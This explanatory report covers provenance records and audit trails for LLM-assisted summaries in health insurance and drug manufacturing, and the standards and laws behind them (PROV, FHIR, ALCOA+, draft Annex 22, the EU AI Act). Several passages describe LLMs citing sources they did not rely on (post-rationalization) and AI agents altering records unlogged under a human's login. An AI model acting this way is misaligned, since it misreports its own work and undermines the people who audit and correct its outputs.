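# Evidence provenance and audit trails for AI-assisted analysis in healthcare and insurance

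## What evidence provenance and audit trails record

Evidence provenance is a record of the documents a statement is based on and every step used to produce the statement from them. An audit trail is a chronological log of actions on a record or system and who or what took them, kept so that other people can check it later. Hospitals, insurers and drug manufacturers kept both long before they used artificial intelligence. Both are harder to keep now that software processes the documents and writes the statement, because a fluent sentence does not show which page it came from.

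In an invented case, a health insurer is paying for a patient's stay in a rehabilitation clinic. The clinic sends the insurer a 400-page medical record, and a reviewer there has to carry out a utilization review, which checks whether care is medically necessary and therefore covered. The reviewer asks a large language model to summarise the record. According to one sentence of the summary, the patient walked 50 metres unaided on 3 March. The reviewer keeps that sentence, and the insurer ends coverage. The patient's daughter remembers the patient using a walking frame, and she appeals. Someone now has to find out where the sentence came from.

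A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to an instruction, called a prompt. It builds the reply piece by piece, usually picking each piece from several likely ones, so the same prompt can give different wording on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the picks vary. An LLM can also produce a plausible statement about a patient that appears nowhere in the patient's record.

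The insurer can give the LLM all 400 pages, or it can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches the record for passages that match the request and gives the LLM only those passages. If the search misses a nurse's note about the walking frame, the LLM doesn't receive the note and can't include it in the summary.

To check the sentence a year later, an auditor needs the insurer to have kept:

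- The document and its version. Clinics correct records and send them again, and page 212 of the second copy may not be page 212 of the first.
- The page. Without it the auditor has to read all 400 to establish that something is absent.
- The text extraction. Software turns scanned pages into text before the model gets them. If it read "5.0" as "50", the model worked from a bad copy, and the scan by itself will not reveal that.
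- The retrieved passages, exactly as the model received them.
- The prompt and the settings. A request for signs that the patient can go home invites a different summary from a neutral request.
- The model version, since a supplier can change the model behind an unchanged product name.
- The output, before anyone touched it.
- The reviewer's edits. If the model wrote "with a frame" and the reviewer shortened the sentence, the error is a human one.
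- The decision, with its author and time.

The physiotherapist's entry of 3 March is the source document, the original record from which the statement comes. A discharge letter that repeats the distance is a copy of the claim and adds no second observation.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) also includes much of this list, starting from what investigators lack when something has gone wrong. In one of its scenarios, a cluster of delayed follow-ups on abnormal test results raises suspicion about a health system's note-drafting assistant. The safety team needs to know which version was running, with which prompt templates and settings, how often clinicians accepted drafts almost unedited, and who approved the wider rollout. In many organisations those facts are scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and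 email threads.

The same researchers want logs to hold as little patient text as possible. Their design can store a short digital fingerprint of the text and point to a fuller store with tighter access. This works for the insurer only if the fuller store lasts as long as an appeal can, because a matching fingerprint confirms that a passage has not changed but can't be used to recover its details, such as a mention of a walking frame.

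### Why either record can exist without the other

Suppose the insurer's systems log every event in order. At 10:02 the reviewer opened the file, at 10:04 the software called the model, at 10:05 it saved a summary, and at 10:31 the reviewer signed the decision. This record meets the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary's definition of an *audit log*, a chronological record of system activities. Although no event is missing, the auditor still can't tell from the log which page the 50 metres came from.

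In the reverse case, the summary links the sentence to page 212 of the second copy and notes the extraction and the model version beside the link. This is good provenance, but the insurer kept no log, so nobody can tell whether the link was there when the reviewer signed or whether someone added it after the appeal arrived.

FHIR, a standard for exchanging health records from the standards body HL7, has separate record types for provenance and audit trails. In HL7's *Resource Provenance*, part of the ballot draft for FHIR Release 6, a Provenance record describes the activity that created, revised, deleted or signed a version of a record. The application that starts the change prepares the Provenance record. An AuditEvent is created as an event occurs, often by the application that responds to the request, and it covers reading and searching as well as writing. The AuditEvents are therefore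 the place to check whether the reviewer opened page 212 before ending coverage.

Ojewale and colleagues also want the audit trail to record decisions about the system itself: who approved this model for this use, on what test results, and under what conditions.

Neither record explains how the model reasoned. The reviewer could ask the LLM why it wrote "unaided" and would get a fluent answer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing what LLM-based systems do, treats a model's stated reasoning as another model output, not an observation of the computation that produced the original output. The insurer may keep the answer, with a time and a model version attached, but that answer also needs checking. Ojewale and colleagues concede that audit trails have a related limit. An auditor can use them to establish the order of events, but has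 to work out by other means which event caused which.

### The example written in the W3C model

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published the general provenance vocabulary on which HL7 based its Provenance record. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a printed book. An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on entities or produces them. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software. The relations between them have past-tense names because provenance describes what has already happened.

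W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) illustrates the vocabulary with a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper chart and traces the chart through the company that drew it to a government dataset. The insurer's sentence can be traced in the same way.

| Part of the case | PROV type | Relation recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Medical record, second copy | Entity | wasDerivedFrom the first copy, as a revision |
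| Text extraction | Activity | used the second copy |
| Extracted text | Entity | wasGeneratedBy the text extraction |
| Retrieved passages | Entity | wasDerivedFrom the extracted text, as quotations |
| Summarising | Activity | used the passages and the prompt; wasAssociatedWith the LLM |
| Draft summary | Entity | wasGeneratedBy the summarising |
| Edited summary | Entity | wasDerivedFrom the draft, as a revision; wasAttributedTo the reviewer |
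| Ending coverage | Activity, with its time | used the edited summary; wasAssociatedWith the reviewer |
| LLM, exact version | Agent (software) | actedOnBehalfOf the reviewer |
| Reviewer | Agent (person) | actedOnBehalfOf the insurer |

Each version of a document is a separate entity, so a corrected record does not silently replace the one the model received. The last two rows use what W3C calls delegation. Whoever delegates a task keeps some responsibility for the outcome, though the vocabulary cannot express how much. Listing an LLM as an agent is only a way of keeping records and does not determine legal liability.

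The 2013 vocabulary has no types for prompts or model settings. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added them in *PROV-AGENT*. Their extension records every call to a model as an activity that uses a prompt and a description of the model (name, provider, temperature and so on) and generates a response. They demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing process under development at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an LLM helps choose the control settings for each layer and one bad choice can spoil the layers after it. An investigator can follow an error forwards as well as back through a connected graph. If the insurer discovers that its extraction software misread scans for a week, it can find every summary and every decision to end coverage that depended on those scans.

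HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a trial-use guide for health data whose working build was numbered 1.0.0 in November 2026, requires a label on every record that AI has influenced. Provenance is optional unless a policy or another rule requires it. A provenance record can name the model and version, the prompts, the patient data used as input and the person who checked the result. The ballot version, which sets out the guide's scope, includes summarising clinical notes among its examples of AI. An insurer that stored its summary in FHIR could therefore comply with the guide by adding only the label, which would show an auditor that AI was involved but would not mention page 212.

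Even with the full table, knowing that the summarising activity used, say, a dozen passages and generated one summary does not establish that the 50 metres came from any particular passage. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint, but nobody would normally say the painting was derived from it. Derivation requires some actual influence, which whoever writes the PROV record must determine by other means. PROV also has no relation for "supports". Wang and colleagues had to add one because support depends on comparing what two texts mean, while PROV's relations describe how things came about.

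### Three questions

The sentence's value as evidence depends on whether the record is complete and unaltered, whether the source supports the sentence, and whether the sentence came from that source. These are three separate questions, and they also apply to a laboratory result or a billed diagnosis.

Whether the record is complete and unaltered depends on the log and whoever keeps it. Wang and colleagues reviewed descriptions of tracing systems and found no established guarantee against later changes to the traces, so a trace is only as trustworthy as the party holding it. This is a problem when the insurer holds the log and the patient disputes the decision. Ojewale and colleagues propose a tamper-evident log, which chains each entry to the one before so that later changes can be detected. But this check covers only events that reached the log. If the reviewer pasted the summary into a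 word processor, changed it there and pasted it back, the chain would stay intact without recording the edit.

The first check is citation validity, which means that the cited page exists and opens at the place given. A reference can fail this check even if it meets the HL7 standard, which requires references in a Provenance record to be unique and unambiguous but does not require that a user can open them. The second check is evidence support, in which someone reads page 212 by itself and judges whether it supports the sentence. If the entry reads "walked 50 m with frame", it does not. A physiotherapist who has the page can make this check without access to the model or its logs, but must also look elsewhere for later corrections. If the clinic withdrew the entry on 4 March, making it worthless as evidence, page 212 may still read exactly as before.

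Even if page 212 does read "walked 50 m unaided", the model may have taken the sentence from elsewhere, perhaps from a treatment goal on another page or from the usual wording of such summaries, and attached page 212 afterwards. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. Its opposite is citation faithfulness, where the model actually relied on the passage it cites, and up to 57% of the citations in their study lacked it. An ordinary log cannot show whether the model relied on page 212, because it records only that the passage went in and the sentence came out. The citation cannot establish this either, because it is a link declared by the system itself, which Wang and colleagues rank as the weakest kind.

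An investigator's remaining option is to remove page 212, run the same request through the same system again, and see whether the sentence changes. Even this can mislead. The sentence may stay the same because another page repeats the distance, or it may change because the model words its summary differently on every run, regardless of the input.

For the appeal, the most important question is whether the cited page supports the sentence. If it does, how the model arrived at the sentence makes little difference to this patient. It matters more for the insurer's later patients, because a system that writes a sentence first and then looks for a page to cite may at some point write a sentence that no page supports and cite one anyway.

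### Who asks for the records

Patients who contest a denial often start with the least evidence. They may be able to get the clinic's record, but the insurer holds the prompt, the retrieved passages and the edits. Courts can order the insurer to hand over this material if it still exists. Payment auditors start with a diagnosis that an insurer has billed for and ask for the medical record that supports it. Insurance examiners look beyond individual claims to how a company chooses and supervises its AI systems. Inspectors of drug manufacturers check who recorded a result, when, and whether anyone changed it. They apply the ALCOA principles, which predate LLMs and require records to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate.

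## Drug manufacturing: European and US rules on electronic records

Drug makers work under detailed rules on electronic records. The main US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997, according to Zamann Pharma's *21 CFR Part 11 IT Guide* (2026). Records are especially important in this industry because buyers can't see whether a tablet contains the right dose, and laboratories usually destroy the tablets they test. The manufacturer sells the rest of the batch based on records of how it was made and what the tested samples contained.

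Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if its manufacture did not follow current good manufacturing practice (CGMP), even if nobody has found a defect in the drug itself. CGMP includes record-keeping. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), lists duties that include documenting certain work when it is performed and keeping complete data from all tests.

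The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) lists misconduct that the FDA has cited in warning letters since 2014. Staff at some factories disabled audit trails during an inspection, ran "unofficial" tests, discarded results and kept testing until a sample passed. Some signed batch records for reviews they had not done. When staff discard a failed result, the numbers left in the record are still correct, so inspectors also need to know how the record was produced.

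### The ALCOA+ principles applied to AI

ALCOA+ adds four principles to the five in ALCOA. PIC/S (2021), a scheme through which national medicines inspectorates cooperate, defines all nine. The examples below use an invented factory that fills glass vials. Its camera uses an image model to reject cracked vials, and its laboratory staff use an LLM to summarise investigations into odd test results.

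- Attributable. The record identifies the person or computer system that did a task, and when. If the model rejects a vial and an operator puts it back on the line, the record needs two decisions with two authors.
- Legible. Readers can understand the record without guessing. A file of model scores without column names fails.
- Contemporaneous. The evidence of a decision, including what influenced it, dates from the time of the decision. An LLM's account, written a month later, of why an analyst dismissed a result does not qualify.
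- Original. The company keeps the first capture of the information. For the camera this is the image, not the word "reject".
- Accurate. The record is truthful. If the summary gives a purity of 99.1% and the instrument measured 91.1%, the record fails even with a perfect log.
- Complete. The record contains everything critical to recreating the event. If an analyst ran the LLM six times and kept the most convenient summary, the other five belong in the record too.
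- Consistent. The company creates and stores information in a uniform way. An LLM that reads 03/04 as 3 April in one summary and 4 March in the next breaks this principle.
- Enduring. The record lasts as long as anyone may need it. A chat history that the supplier deletes after 30 days does not.
- Available. Reviewers can open the record throughout that period. Prompts that sit on a supplier's server and that the factory can't export fail this test even if the supplier never deletes them.

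Most of these principles concern whether the record is complete and unaltered. Accuracy also concerns whether the source supports the statement. PIC/S's *Chapter 4*, a 2025 draft of the documentation chapter it shares with the EU, adds a tenth principle, "traceable", meaning the ability to follow the history, modification or location of data through recorded identifications. The draft would also have companies keep enough information to reconstruct every step between raw data and a reported figure, which is closer to evidence provenance than any of the older principles. For the LLM summary, that information would plausibly include the extracted text, the retrieved passages and the prompt.

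In its 2021 guidance, PIC/S also tells companies and inspectors not to rely solely on summary reports that one factory sends to another. These reports often omit critical supporting data, so a reader can't use them to review the original. An authorised person at the original site should sign a declaration that the summary is authentic and accurate. The warning applies equally well to LLM summaries, and a factory that followed this practice for them would need someone willing to sign after reading the underlying data.

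### What the audit trail must contain

The US requirements are in eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, the section of Part 11 on systems whose owners control access to them. It was in force in June 2026. The European Commission's *Annex 11* (2011), part of its GMP guidelines, is the EU counterpart and also remains in force. PIC/S's *Annex 11* is the 2025 draft of the replacement for the 2011 version.

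| | Part 11 (in force) | Annex 11 of 2011 (in force) | Annex 11 draft of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to have a trail | Yes | Companies consider one, after a risk assessment | Yes, where users can create, modify or delete data |
| Who | Not named in the audit-trail clause; other clauses limit access to authorised people | The operator's identity | The user, and the user's role if there are several |
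| What | Entries and actions that create, modify or delete records; earlier information stays readable | Changes and deletions relevant to GMP | The data, with old and new values |
| When | Date and time | Date and time | Date and time of the event, with time zone if applicable |
| Why | Not mentioned | A documented reason | A reason, which the system prompts the user to enter |
| Review of the trail | Open to FDA review and copying | Regular | By people not directly involved in the work, normally before batch release |
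| Switching it off | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Only by an administrator with no GMP duties, and the act itself leaves an entry |

The FDA's nonbinding 2018 guidance fills some of the gaps in the US column. Its example is high performance liquid chromatography, in which an instrument separates a sample into its components and plots each as a peak. The analyst's settings determine how the software measures the peaks, and moving the baseline can make a peak look smaller. The FDA therefore expects the audit trail to include the user name, the time of the run, the measurement settings, and details of and justification for any reprocessing. An LLM's prompt has much the same role as those settings, because a different prompt can produce a different summary of the same laboratory data.

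Under the guidance, an original test result also stays in the full batch record, beside the investigation report, even if a scientifically sound investigation justifies not using it. Without a similar rule for LLM outputs, an analyst could regenerate a summary until an unwelcome finding disappeared, much as a lab might keep testing a sample until it passes.

The draft Annex 11 has the fullest provisions on reviewing audit trails. Reading every entry may not be effective, so reviewers should target the riskiest data and look for repeated activities, omissions and unauthorised deviations. They should also verify the reasons people gave for changes. Results that directly affect a batch's release must reach the Qualified Person, the expert who certifies batches for release in the EU. Companies must be able to export the trail in a searchable, sortable format, which rules out a locked PDF.

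The draft leaves a gap for AI, however. Its section on audit trails requires systems to log "all manual user interactions", which covers an analyst retyping a result but not an AI agent changing the same result through a software interface. The draft's glossary defines an audit trail more broadly, as a record from which someone can reconstruct the creation, modification or deletion of a record, and the attributable principle expressly covers computer systems. A cautious company would log the agent's changes anyway. It would also give the agent its own account, because changes made under an analyst's login are recorded in the analyst's name, though the analyst may not have seen them. The final text should drop the word "manual" to make clear that systems must log agents' changes too.

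### Draft Annex 22 and its limits on AI

The EU and PIC/S published the drafts of Chapter 4, Annex 11 and a new Annex 22 on AI on 7 July 2025 and took comments until 7 October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). An inspectors' working group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted all three in cooperation with PIC/S. The European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* states that the aims are to support innovation and keep standards aligned internationally.

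PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers models that learned their function from data and directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It calls these uses critical. A model in a critical use must be static, meaning it does not keep learning during operation, and deterministic, meaning it gives identical outputs for identical inputs. Generative AI and LLMs are outside the scope, and "such models should not be used in critical GMP applications". In non-critical work, qualified staff must take responsibility for whether the output is suitable.

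An LLM with frozen parameters is static, but its wording usually varies between runs, so it isn't deterministic. If a company made its LLM return the same text every time, the apparent reason for the exclusion would be gone, but the exclusion would still apply because the draft names LLMs explicitly.

The vial camera could qualify. Before testing, a process expert would have to approve a description of the model's purpose and expected inputs, including rare ones. The factory might divide these inputs into subgroups, such as hairline cracks and chipped rims. It would then set pass marks for measures such as sensitivity, the share of cracked vials that the model detects. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors catch 95 of every 100 cracked vials, a model that catches 93 fails. A factory that has never measured its inspectors' performance must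 do so first.

The draft's most detailed requirements are for test data. The data must cover every subgroup in sufficient numbers, and the factory must verify the labels to a very high standard, for example by having several experts judge the same images independently. The factory must also justify any data it leaves out. The draft advises against using generative AI to create test data.

Test data must also stay separate from training data, because a model trained on the test images can score well without having learned to recognise cracks. Where a company splits one pool of data into training and test sets, the developers must never have had access to the test set, and an audit trail must log access to it. The company normally may not use one photograph of a vial for training and another of the same vial for the final test. It also records how many times it has used each test set, because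 developers who adjust a model after every failed test gradually fit it to the test data. The company keeps the test data, all the test documentation and, where relevant, the physical vials.

For explanations, the draft suggests SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each feature of an input contributed to a result, and heat maps, which highlight the influential parts of an image. With these tools, a reviewer might discover that the camera model rejects vials because of a lamp's reflection that happened to appear in most training pictures of cracks. This is the only part of the draft that deals with the third question, whether the source produced the statement. But the tools only estimate influence, and the draft requires records of features and confidence scores during testing, not for every vial on the line. In operation, a threshold should ensure that the model classifies only when this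 is suitable, and the company should consider an "undecided" result when confidence is very low. An inspector who wants to know why the model passed a particular vial may therefore have neither an explanation nor a score, unless the factory chose to keep them.

Once the model is in use, any change to it, the surrounding system or the process has to go through change control. This includes a change of glass supplier, because it changes the model's input. The company documents the change, decides whether to retest and fully justifies any decision not to. It also monitors whether the model's performance drops and whether the inputs drift from those used in testing. The draft Annex 11 adds that contracts with service providers should cover the release of new versions and the customer's chance to test them first, which would matter for hosted models. A drug maker might have to negotiate for this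 with suppliers that update models on their own schedule.

The draft lets a company test a model less if a person makes the final decision, but the company must then keep records of the human review, which may have to cover every output. It must also monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for manual work. The draft therefore treats human review as a process that can fail. An operator who approves 2,000 model outputs in a shift without correcting any may have stopped checking them, and only records of the review would reveal this.

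Companies can't pass responsibility for any of this to a supplier or to the software. Under the draft PIC/S chapter on documentation, the drug maker remains accountable for the integrity of records that AI produced or processed.

### What determinism gives an inspector

The draft contains no argument for determinism, but determinism would help an inspector in two ways. First, the inspector could replay a decision by running the stored image through the stored model and comparing the result with the log, rather than relying on the factory's account of what the model did. If the camera model now rejects a vial that the log lists as accepted, then the image, the model, its settings or the log entry has changed.

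The second gain is that testing takes fewer runs. Suppose a variable model misjudges a particular image in 5% of runs. A single run has a 95% chance of missing the fault. The chance that *n* independent runs all miss it is 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at 59 runs. A test set of 1,000 images would therefore need 59,000 runs to reach that level of assurance for each image. With a deterministic model, 1,000 runs show exactly what it does with those images.

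However, this certainty applies only to identical inputs, which a production line hardly ever supplies. Two photographs of the same vial differ slightly in light and position, and a deterministic model may accept one and reject the other. It can also make the same mistake every time. If it accepts a cracked vial, replaying the image confirms only that the log accurately recorded the decision, and the vial may already have been shipped to a hospital.

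Factories have always relied on human inspectors, whose judgments vary. Nobody can rerun an inspector's visual check, and the ALCOA principles, developed partly for such work, require a record made at the time, with a name on it, and the original material wherever it survives. This is a good argument for accepting complete logs from a model whose output varies. If the factory logs every run in full, an auditor can establish what the LLM wrote and compare it with the laboratory data. For an investigation summary, this comparison is more useful than rerunning the model because it tests whether the summary is right.

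Complete logging, which includes runs whose output nobody used, still has limits. An inspector can detect a false log entry by rerunning a deterministic model, but if the model's output varies between runs, a different result doesn't prove the entry false, and the inspector has to rely on the log alone. A log also can't show how often the model would have written something else, so the company has to repeat runs during testing and report how much the results vary.

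Excluding LLMs therefore looks sensible where the output takes effect before anyone can check it, as on a fast filling line. The exclusion is harder to defend for a summary that an analyst can check line by line against stored data before a batch is released. That summary may well count as critical, because it affects data integrity and perhaps the release decision. For such uses, requiring full logs, repeated testing and a documented check against the source would protect patients better than requiring identical outputs.

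### The industry's objection and the timetable

Many companies objected to the exclusion during the consultation. Brendan Cuddy of the EMA described the comments at an industry conference in Copenhagen in April 2026, according to *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026). A major theme was that guidance should not categorically prohibit a technology such as LLMs. Many respondents wanted the rules to depend on how critical the use is, what the model is for, and what controls and oversight apply to it.

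The EMA responded by holding a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, with an open first day for experts and a closed second day for the drafting group. Much of it concerned guardrails, which are controls supposed to prevent, detect or contain bad outputs. On its *Good manufacturing practice* event page, the agency asked how reliably guardrails can deal with fabricated data, whether they do enough for auditability and traceability, and what happens when they run outside the manufacturer's direct control. It also asked whether some critical decisions should be excluded because no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough, so it had not committed to dropping the exclusion altogether.

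EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists speakers from industry and professional associations as leaders of all six topics on the open day. These associations know the factories, but most of their members would like to use the technology. The EMA also invited academics and regulators, and it asked the topic leaders to report where experts disagreed. Failure data from real deployments, which the EMA requested in its questions, would make the answers more convincing.

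*Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) argues that even if the exclusion were removed, LLMs would still conflict with the rest of the draft. A drug maker can't prove that its test data were absent from a supplier's unknown training data. An LLM's explanation comes after the fact, and the probabilities it assigns to words do not measure whether a statement is true. These are serious obstacles if the final annex keeps its present requirements. The first is perhaps the easiest to get around, because the company can test the model on records created after the supplier finished training it, which the draft already accepts.

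None of the three EU texts was final as of the latest available information. Paris reports that by April 2026 the drafters had finished reviewing comments on Chapter 4 and Annex 22, but still had about 2,900 comments on Annex 11 to review in detail and expected to finish over the summer. The software company Scilife cites an EMA work plan that schedules delivery of the final Annex 22 to the Commission for the last quarter of 2026. Minutes of a June meeting, published by EMA (2026), list early 2027 for publication. Until a new version takes effect, inspectors apply the 2011 Annex 11, which does not mention AI.

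### AI evidence in US drug applications

The FDA has addressed a different use of AI, in which a company relies on a model's output to convince the agency that a drug is safe, effective or well made. Its main text on this is *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), which was still a draft in July 2026. The draft covers laboratory and animal studies, clinical trials, monitoring after approval, and manufacturing, but not drug discovery, according to Big Molecule Watch's *FDA Publishes Its First Draft Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By its own count, the FDA had already received more than 500 drug and biological product submissions with AI components since 2016.

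The draft sets out a seven-step process for judging whether a model's output is credible. Faegre Drinker's *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry on What Information to Provide* (2025) explains that the assessment depends on the model's task, which the FDA calls its context of use, and on the risk the model poses in that task. This approach is close to what the industry wanted from the EMA. According to the manufacturers' federation IFPMA (2026), the FDA has also made AI a priority in its advanced manufacturing programme.

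Credibility and traceability are different, though. Suppose a company uses a model to measure tumours on scans and submits the measurements as evidence that its drug works. A credibility assessment can show that the model generally measures tumours well enough, but a reviewer who doubts one patient's figure needs that patient's scan, the model version that measured it, the original output and any later correction. Where Part 11 applies, it requires an audit trail of the electronic record's creation and correction, and a history of changes to system documentation. It does not specifically require each measurement to be linked to a model version.

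The FDA draft has a separate part on keeping a model's outputs credible over its life cycle. If the company updates the model halfway through the trial, some of a patient's measurements come from the old version and some from the new. A tumour could then appear to shrink because the software changed. A reviewer could detect this only if the dataset records the model version for every measurement.

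## The EU AI Act: logging duties for health insurers and medical software

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It covers most sectors, including health insurance and medical software. Unlike the draft Annex 22 for drug factories, it allows LLMs in high-stakes work if companies meet its conditions. Its logging and retention duties apply only to systems it classifies as high-risk, so an insurer must first establish what it uses a system for.

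The Act divides these duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A hospital that buys scan-reading software is a deployer, while an insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model has the duties of both.

### Which systems count as high-risk

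Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 5(c) covers systems intended for assessing risks and setting prices for individual people in life and health insurance. Suppose an insurer asks an LLM to summarise an applicant's medical records, and the summary includes the sentence "type 2 diabetes since 2021". The underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, adds 40% to the premium. This use is high-risk under the Act. Point 5(c) does not cover motor or home insurance.

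A provider may conclude that a listed system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting files. The provider must document that assessment before the system goes on the market, and national authorities can ask to see it. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Profiling includes automated evaluation of a person's health, so a tool that picks out an applicant's risk factors for an underwriter would probably be excluded from the exemption.

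A private insurer's ordinary claims handling is not on the list of high-risk uses, because the insurer has already assessed the risk and set the price by the time it decides whether to pay for treatment. In the invented rehabilitation case, a private insurer in the EU would have no high-risk duties for the LLM summary that led it to end coverage. It would have those duties if it used the same model on the same records to price the patient's next policy. This distinction is hard to defend, because losing rehabilitation can harm a patient more than paying a higher premium.

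Public insurance may be treated differently because point 5(a) covers AI that public authorities, or companies acting on their behalf, use to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits and services, including healthcare. It could apply to a statutory sickness fund that uses an LLM to help end a patient's coverage. It could also apply to a private company that administers a public scheme, depending on how closely the company acts for the state. A private claims system could also become high-risk if the insurer uses its output to help set the customer's next premium.

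Medical software qualifies as high-risk under a different provision, Article 6(1). The AI must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must need a conformity assessment by an outside body. Under EU medical device law, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs this assessment, so a program that marks possible tumours on scans is normally high-risk. A program that summarises records purely for a payment decision has no medical purpose, so it is not a medical device.

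*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI used solely for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes no longer qualifies unless its failure would endanger health or safety. On an infusion pump, the definition would cover a feature that limits the dose but normally not one that helps nurses find a menu.

### Who must keep what, and for how long

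| Article | Who | What | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Builds in automatic recording of events | Over the system's lifetime |
| 18 | Provider | Keeps technical and quality-management documentation, the EU declaration of conformity and any decisions of the outside assessor | Until 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| 19 | Provider | Keeps automatic logs under its control | As long as the system's purpose requires, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise |
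| 26 | Deployer | Keeps automatic logs under its control | The same as for the provider |
| 86 | Deployer | Explains certain decisions to the affected person on request | No retention period |

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the official text, sets a design requirement. The events to log are those relevant to spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after sale, and monitoring its operation at the deployer. The article lists fields to log for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, but not for insurers or hospitals. The biometric fields are the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company guide, presents these items as the minimum for all high-risk systems, so an insurer that copied it would be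 following a list written for a different technology.

The Act requires documentation to be kept much longer than logs. Three years after an underwriter raised a premium, an auditor should still be able to learn how the provider designed and tested the model, but the log of what the model did with the applicant's file may already have been deleted. Logs must be kept for at least six months, and for a period that suits the system's purpose. Insurers commonly sell health policies by the year, so an insurer that deletes its logs before the first renewal will struggle to argue that it met the second requirement.

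Articles 19 and 26 require financial institutions, including insurers, that are subject to EU governance requirements to keep the logs as part of their records under financial services law. An insurer therefore needs to check its national rules on insurance records before it adopts a six-month deletion schedule.

Both articles also apply only to logs "under their control". If a software supplier hosts the pricing tool and holds the logs, the insurer may have no logs to keep. The supplier then has its own duty to keep them as provider, but the insurer would have to request each log from it. The insurer should settle access to the logs in the contract before anyone disputes a premium. If the insurer is the provider and builds the tool on another company's LLM, the amended Article 25 requires a written agreement on the information and technical access the insurer needs to comply.

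Article 86 lets a person demand a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision about them and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The diabetic applicant could use this right, but a patient whose scan was misread by a medical device could use it only if the device also had a use listed in Annex III.

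An insurer might tell the applicant that an AI tool summarised the records and that a recorded diabetes diagnosis raised the price. That arguably covers the main elements of the decision without identifying the page that records the diagnosis. An applicant who has never had diabetes needs that page, because it would show whether the mistake was the doctor's or the model's. An insurer that has kept the link between the diagnosis and the page can give a much better answer, but Article 86 doesn't expressly require insurers to create that link.

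The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In a February 2025 credit-assessment case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU Court of Justice held that this information includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. A private insurer that denied claims with no real human involvement could fall under this rule even though Annex III does not cover it. The rehabilitation patient would find the rule harder to use because a reviewer signed the decision.

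### The new dates and the unfinished standards

None of the logging and retention duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It left the text of Articles 12, 18, 19 and 26 unchanged. The duties will apply to Annex III systems, including health insurance pricing, from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

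Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation, is in a different chapter that the Omnibus did not postpone. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives an amended timetable in which the general application date is still 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists. An insurer could reply that the right depends on a system being high-risk, and that the classification rules in Article 6 do not apply until December 2027. The insurer's argument looks stronger, but the drafters could have avoided the dispute by postponing Article 86 as well.

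Systems already in use get further relief. If a provider lawfully puts one unit of a system into service before the relevant date, it can keep supplying the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. An insurer could launch a pricing tool in November 2027 and run it for years without keeping the logs the Act requires. Replacing the LLM inside the tool would probably be a significant change, though the Omnibus recital on this grace period doesn't address that case.

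By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 can be limited because product law, such as the medical device rules, gives equal or better protection. This may reduce a device manufacturer's duties under Articles 12, 18 and 19, but not a hospital's duties under Article 26. A hospital could therefore still have to keep logs from a device whose manufacturer no longer had to build in all the logging that Article 12 requires.

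The postponement was partly due to missing technical standards. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Commission requested standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows a harmonised standard, one listed in the EU's Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. As of 21 October 2026, the only such standard for the Act was on quality management. It became applicable on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert.

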